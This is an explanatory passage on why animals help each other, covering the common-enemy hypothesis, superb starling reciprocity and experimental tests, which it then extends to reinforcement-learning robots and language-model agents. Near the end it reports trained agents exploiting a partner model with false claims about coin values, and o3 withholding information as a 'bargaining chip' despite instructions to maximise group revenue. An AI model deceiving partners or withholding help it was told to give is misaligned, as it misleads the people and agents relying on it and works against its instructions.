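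In this model, a selfish animal guards only if the threat is great enough. Suppose that guarding reduces the guard's fitness by 3 units but adds 2 units to each of the five group members, including the guard. A selfish animal won't guard, even though the benefits to the group would total 10 units. If the danger doubles and guarding adds 4 units to each animal, a selfish one will guard, and its companions will benefit as a by-product.

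This illustrates the common-enemy hypothesis, which holds that a sufficiently hostile environment makes mutual help worthwhile for each individual. The enemy may be a predator, cold, drought or anything else that threatens the whole group.

However, game theorists have found that harsher conditions can also discourage animals from helping, especially when one animal's efforts achieve little without another's. Suppose two neighbours share a food store worth 10 units to each, and they lose it if any attack succeeds. The store has a 0.9 probability of surviving an attack if both animals defend it, 0.6 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. An animal that defends loses 2 units, however many attacks there are. The table shows how much an animal gains by defending, before subtracting those 2 units.

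| Number of attacks | Gain if neighbour defends | Gain if neighbour doesn't | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Don't defend |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Defend |
| 5 | 5.1 | 0.8 | Defend only if the neighbour does |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0 | Don't defend |

The step from no attacks to one fits the common-enemy hypothesis. With five attacks, defending is more valuable than with one if the neighbour also defends, but a lone defender will probably lose the store. This is a stag hunt, and if the animals meet at random, defending will spread only if more than about 29 per cent of the population already does it. With 20 attacks, even two defenders will probably fail, so neither has a reason to try.

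Finding more help in harsher places would therefore fit the common-enemy hypothesis, but finding less wouldn't rule out that the help was a by-product. Mesterton-Gibbons notes that competition and dominance may also strongly affect whether animals help through mutualism or reciprocity, though he and Dugatkin did not yet understand how. Harsh conditions can also make a returned favour more valuable, as they may for superb starlings.

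### Starlings that return help years later

Superb starlings live in Kenya in groups of relatives and non-relatives, and breeding pairs rely on helpers to feed and defend their chicks. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* is based on a study of nine groups over 40 breeding seasons in 20 years. The data include more than 12,000 visits to 410 nests, involving 563 helpers.

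Helpers favoured their relatives. An increase in relatedness from 0 to 0.19 was associated with a 76 per cent higher rate of helping. But kinship can't explain all of this behaviour, because even birds that had stayed in the group where they hatched gave more than half of their help to non-relatives.

The researchers also found that starlings often switched between breeding and helping, so a bird could later receive help from one it had helped. They observed this in 142 of the 528 pairs in which they could have, with an average of 272 days between help given and help received. Birds in these pairs helped at 3.4 times the rate of birds in other pairs, or 2.7 times after adjusting for kinship. Birds that had joined from other groups accounted for most of this pattern.

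Birds concentrated their help on particular unrelated breeders far more than in any of 5,000 simulations that shuffled help at random among the possible helpers. This is hard to explain if they helped non-relatives only to enlarge the group, because then it shouldn't matter much which breeders they helped. About half of the reciprocating pairs were of the same sex, so access to mates can't be the whole explanation either.

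The researchers nevertheless say that pseudo-reciprocity is hard to reject, because helping could bring many kinds of by-product benefit. They add that these benefits can coexist with reciprocity, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

The study also does not establish whether giving help *causes* a bird to receive it, because the main analysis counts a pair as reciprocating whether the return help came before or after the help being measured. Two birds that often spent time together might help each other often, even if neither would have stopped when the other did. The researchers call for experiments to separate the mechanisms.

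Under West and colleagues' definition, the help would count as cooperation if either kind of return depended on the breeder's gain. But a male who got a chance to mate simply by being near the nest would benefit even if the food he delivered did the breeders no good, so this return wouldn't make his help count as cooperation.

Short studies could easily miss reciprocity of this kind. In the starling data, the preference for relatives was clear after 3 breeding seasons, but detecting reciprocal help took at least 27. So a ten-year study that found only help for relatives would be weak evidence that the birds never reciprocate.

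### How to test whether the recipient's gain matters

Field researchers can measure how much food a sentinel misses, how well chicks survive and which birds help each other, but these measurements seldom show whether the recipient's gain contributes to selection for helping. To test that, researchers would have to change the recipient's benefit without changing the actor's direct benefit.

Researchers studying starlings, for example, could give some breeders so much extra food that helpers' deliveries no longer affected the chicks' survival. They would then compare the lifetime reproduction of birds with stronger and weaker inherited tendencies to help. The following numbers are invented.

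| Average lifetime offspring | Strong tendency to help | Weak tendency to help |
|---|---|---|
| Helping improves breeders' success | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Helping makes no difference to breeders | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Every bird does better with the extra food, because more chicks survive and the groups grow. But the advantage of a strong tendency to help falls from 0.5 offspring to 0.3. The lost 0.2 depends on the breeders' gain, while the remaining 0.3 might come from something else, such as practice at raising chicks. If the advantage had stayed at 0.5, the breeders' gain would have contributed nothing to it. Researchers would also have to count extra offspring raised by the helpers' relatives, weighted by relatedness, and check that strong helpers weren't just healthier birds.

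Superb starlings can live for at least 19 years, so such an experiment would take decades. Shorter experiments can test part of the causal chain. Researchers played recordings that made particular dwarf mongooses seem to be guarding more than they were, and those mongooses received more grooming from their companions later that day. This is good evidence that mongooses reward apparent help. To show that the reward influences selection, researchers would still need to find out whether the extra grooming helps a mongoose survive or reproduce.

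## Whether the distinction applies to trained AI agents

Testing whether a recipient's gain matters is much faster with artificial agents than with starlings, because researchers decide what each agent gains and can repeat the training with different gains.

AI researchers usually identify cooperation by its results. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) define problems of cooperation as those in which agents "seek ways to jointly improve their welfare". They take the agents' basic preferences as given, so they don't ask why an agent helps. Nobody seems to have published a study that applies West and colleagues' definition to trained agents. Applying it to them is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how closely training resembles natural selection.

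### How reward resembles selection

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links situations to actions, to make actions that earned more than average more likely. Psychologists describe animal learning in a similar way. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* explains that when a pigeon pecks a key and gets a food pellet, the pellet favours pecking over the bird's other behaviours. B. F. Skinner called this "selection by consequences". According to *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, he thought it occurred only in living things "or in machines made by living things".

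Suppose a robot clears a blocked corridor on 20 per cent of its trips. Clearing earns 5 and leaving the corridor blocked earns nothing, so the robot earns 1 on average and clearing earns 4 more than average. In replicator dynamics, a standard equation for how types spread through a population, a type's share grows at a rate equal to that share multiplied by its advantage over the average. Here the rate is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so a learning step of 0.01 raises clearing from 20 to 20.8 per cent. The same equation describes a large population in which 20 per cent of the robots always clear corridors and robots that earn more leave more copies. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) points out that drawing an action from a policy is equivalent to drawing an individual at random from such a population. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), several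 standard learning rules approach this equation as their steps become very small.

Theorists still disagree about what the resemblance between learning and evolution means. In *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, Borgstede (2024) contrasts Skinner's view that the two share one causal principle with the objection that the comparison is misleading because natural selection shaped the mechanisms of learning. Borgstede treats individuals as the units of selection, since behaviours neither reproduce nor die. On his account, an event reinforces an animal's behaviour if the event tends to go with higher fitness.

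A robot's reward need not be connected to fitness, because its designers can reward anything, including another robot's gain. But West and colleagues' question still makes sense, since we can ask whether training favours a behaviour at least partly because it benefits a recipient.

### Three reasons to clear a corridor

Suppose robots A and B deliver parcels in the same building. Clearing a corridor earns A a reward of 5 by shortening its route, and also saves B 3. If A's training counts only its own reward, A learns to clear the corridor. It would learn the same thing if B didn't exist, so B's benefit is a by-product.

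A's designers could instead add half of B's gain to A's reward. Clearing is then worth 6.5 to A, so A again learns to clear the corridor, and an observer would see no difference in the robots' behavior.

Now suppose A's route changes, so that clearing the corridor lowers its own reward by 1. If the designers retrain A on its own reward alone, it stops clearing the corridor. If A's reward also includes half of B's gain, it continues, because −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

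B's gain can also affect what A learns without being part of A's reward. Suppose that B unloads its parcels sooner when it arrives early, and that this later saves A 2. Clearing the corridor then brings A a net gain of 1 even after A's route has changed, and A can learn to keep clearing it if the algorithm credits the later saving to the earlier action.

| What clearing is worth to A | A uses the corridor | A no longer uses it |
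|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 5 | −1 |
| Own reward, with B's response | 7 | 1 |
| Own reward plus half of B's gain | 6.5 | 0.5 |

B's response corresponds to the return in the microbe model, and the weight on B's gain corresponds to relatedness. If B does not respond, A keeps clearing after the route changes if that weight is more than one third. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes the comparison with relatedness literally. It notes that multi-agent training usually makes agents cooperate fully or not at all, whereas evolution favours degrees of collaboration that depend on how closely individuals are related.

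Under the selected-for definition, A never cooperates in the top row. It cooperates in the lower two rows, even while it still uses the corridor, because B's gain contributes to what training favours.

To find out which row a robot belongs in, its designers can train a new copy, leaving B's gain out of A's reward and making sure that B's later behaviour doesn't depend on that gain. If the new copy doesn't clear the corridor, B's gain was necessary. If it does, A's own reward was enough, though B's gain might still have contributed. The designers have to retrain the robot because a finished policy will keep clearing the corridor however they change the reward, just as the evening bats kept nursing after the return had disappeared.

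Biologists can rarely run this test, though Harcombe's experiments with *Salmonella* came close.

### Agents that share their rewards

Most experiments with several learning agents use social dilemmas, in which an agent gives up some of its own reward by helping. These experiments therefore resemble the corridor after A's route has changed, when self-interest no longer produces help. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) contrasts this use of social dilemmas with the hypothesis that human cooperation began in situations like the stag hunt.

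*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) reports early experiments that varied how much an agent's reward depended on its own payoff, its team's average and the average of the whole system. In one experiment, 25 agents in five teams met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Each agent knew only which team its partner belonged to.

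Agents that learned from their own payoff quickly began to defect against everyone, while agents that learned from the system's average payoff cooperated with everyone. The two groups differed only in whose gains counted toward the reward, which is good evidence that the recipients' gains explain the cooperation.

The agents that learned from their team's average reward are harder to classify. As expected, they cooperated with teammates, but nearly all of them also cooperated with other teams. Each act of cooperation with another team lowered their own team's reward. Radke and colleagues suspect this happened because teammates' rewards gave a strong signal in favour of cooperating and shared rewards varied less from one game to the next.

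The reward never included the outsiders' gains, so this help isn't cooperation under the selected-for definition. But it isn't a by-product of self-interest either, because the helper loses something by it. It resembles human altruism under the "big mistake" hypothesis, which Nisioti and Moulin-Frier describe. According to that hypothesis, people evolved to help others in small groups, where kinship or reciprocity made helping worthwhile, and still help when neither applies.

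In another experiment, six agents in teams of two earned 1 for each apple they picked. Apples grew only if somebody cleaned a river, which earned nothing directly. Agents that learned only from their own apples did worst. When all six shared their rewards equally, four usually cleaned and two picked, and the average reward was about 230. When one-fifth of each agent's reward came from its own payoff and four-fifths from the average payoff of all six, two cleaned and four picked, and the average reward rose to about 306.

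Giving more weight to others' gains doesn't always benefit those others more. When agents shared all rewards equally, one that cleaned got as much from the apples as one that picked them, so it had little incentive to start picking, even though everyone would have gained if it had.

This result also shows a weakness of the retraining test. Changing the reward changes what training favours, but it can also change how easily agents learn. If help disappears after retraining, helping may no longer raise the helper's reward, or the agents may have failed to discover that it does. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) supports this concern by showing mathematically that the payoff that determines which policies spread can depend on the learning process.

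### Language models and a partner's response

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing all three reasons for helping. The researchers further trained existing language models on two-player games. In one game, the players repeatedly divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player has only part of the information that determines who values the coins more, so they exchange messages before claiming coins. If they claim more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their claims.

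If both players claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less claims none, the other gets 100 and the average is 50. That player therefore loses 5 by claiming none, and the other gains 50. The table shows average rewards per round.

| What training counted | Playing its own kind | Playing an agent trained on its own reward |
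|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' rewards added together | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Own reward and the partner's likely response | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The agents that learned only from their own reward told the truth in their messages but then claimed all the coins. Agents that also learned from their partner's reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but greedy agents could exploit them.

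Advantage Alignment, the method in the last row, adds a term to the ordinary learning rule. The term multiplies how well the partner is doing by how well the agent has recently done. Training therefore reinforces actions that benefit the partner when the agent has been doing better than expected, and discourages them when it has been doing worse. The resulting agents cooperated with each other but stopped cooperating when a partner became greedy.

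Advantage Alignment combines two of the reasons for clearing the corridor. Its learning rule includes a term for the partner's gain, but only because the method assumes that partners choose actions that benefit themselves, so changing a partner's payoffs can change its behaviour. Help that depends on this term would count as cooperation under the selected-for definition.

Piche and colleagues also ran a test much like the retraining test, removing this term and keeping the rest of the method. The average reward fell from 2.96 to 1.0 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and from about 41 to 29 in the coin game. Every run without the term ended in greedy play. This is good evidence that counting the partner's gain produced the help, although they used only three runs for each comparison. Two of eight runs with the full method also ended in greedy play, so it wasn't completely reliable.

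In another comparison, the researchers trained new agents only on their own reward, against partners that did not learn. The new agents learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, but against GPT-OSS-120B, an existing language model, they learned to exploit it, sometimes by making false claims about who valued the coins more. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the partner behaved.

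However, this doesn't show that the Advantage Alignment agent's *gain* mattered. The agent could see what its partner had claimed, and it might have rewarded a modest claim even if it had gained nothing as a result. The selected-for definition requires the return to depend on the gain, so researchers would need to separate the effect of the gain from the effect of the claim.

### Help that earns the helper nothing

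In the middle case of the corridor example, A neither gains nor loses anything by clearing the corridor. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight language models from 2025 in a similar situation. Ten agents running the same model held different pieces of information, and each needed pieces from the others to complete its tasks. An agent gained nothing and lost nothing by sending a piece, and it kept a copy. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

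The models differed greatly in how much information they shared. GPT-5-mini answered 45 per cent of requests truthfully, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 108 per cent because it sent more pieces than others had asked for. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as a simple program that always shared. In its reasoning, o3 often wrote about information as something to trade, and once called one piece "a great bargaining chip".

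Yadav and colleagues then paid the sender a bonus for each piece it shared, worth a tenth of a completed task. With the bonus, o3 completed 191 per cent more tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 1 per cent more. If o3 helped only for the bonus, the recipient's benefit would be a by-product, because the bonus rewarded sending pieces whether or not the recipient succeeded. Researchers could test whether the recipient's gain also influenced o3 by paying the same bonus for sending pieces that nobody needed.

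The bonus changed the models' payoffs after their training had finished, so it doesn't show where their responses came from. They might have learned to share or bargain from earlier rewards, human writing or both. The blue jays' feeding games likewise don't show where the birds' responses came from.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Natural selection acts on a population, but training can change a single agent. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that the usual method of training neural networks is still a form of selection, because it makes many small changes that improve performance. But the training algorithm calculates which changes to make, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) instead compares training one agent to the development of one organism. On this view, selection happens when developers, customers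 and regulators decide which models to copy, use or ban.

Training and the choice of which system to release can favour the same behaviour for different reasons. Suppose a company trains ten assistants only to finish tasks quickly, then releases the one that users find most helpful. The users' gain explains why the company released that assistant rather than another, but not what training reinforced in it. Anyone who claims that an AI system helps *because* others benefit therefore has to specify which process they mean.

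Language models also learn from human text before they receive any reward. In the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, all the models initially earned more than mutual defection would have given them, and became greedy only after training on their own reward. The retraining test can show whether a reward maintains help, but not where the help came from. Some training uses no reward. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated what a self-interested player and a morally motivated player would choose, and trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices. The partner's gain could affect the model only through the examples it copied.

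A trained agent's behavior also depends on its designers' intentions, which have no counterpart in natural selection. Suppose A never needed the corridor, but its designers give it a reward of 5 for clearing it because they want B to get through. A's reward doesn't include B's gain, so leaving that gain out of the training would change nothing. But the designers would stop rewarding A if B no longer used the corridor, so B's gain explains why the reward exists, though not how A learns from it.

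Finally, we can't infer what an agent will do in new conditions just from what training rewarded. If A's reward included half of B's gain, A may have learned to help B, or only to clear that corridor. Both policies would earn the same reward during training. *MoralReason* (2025) raises a similar problem with earlier work that rewarded language models for following moral theories. It notes that the tests were so similar to the training that success was little evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere. To tell which policy A learned, the designers could send B down a different corridor and see which one A clears.
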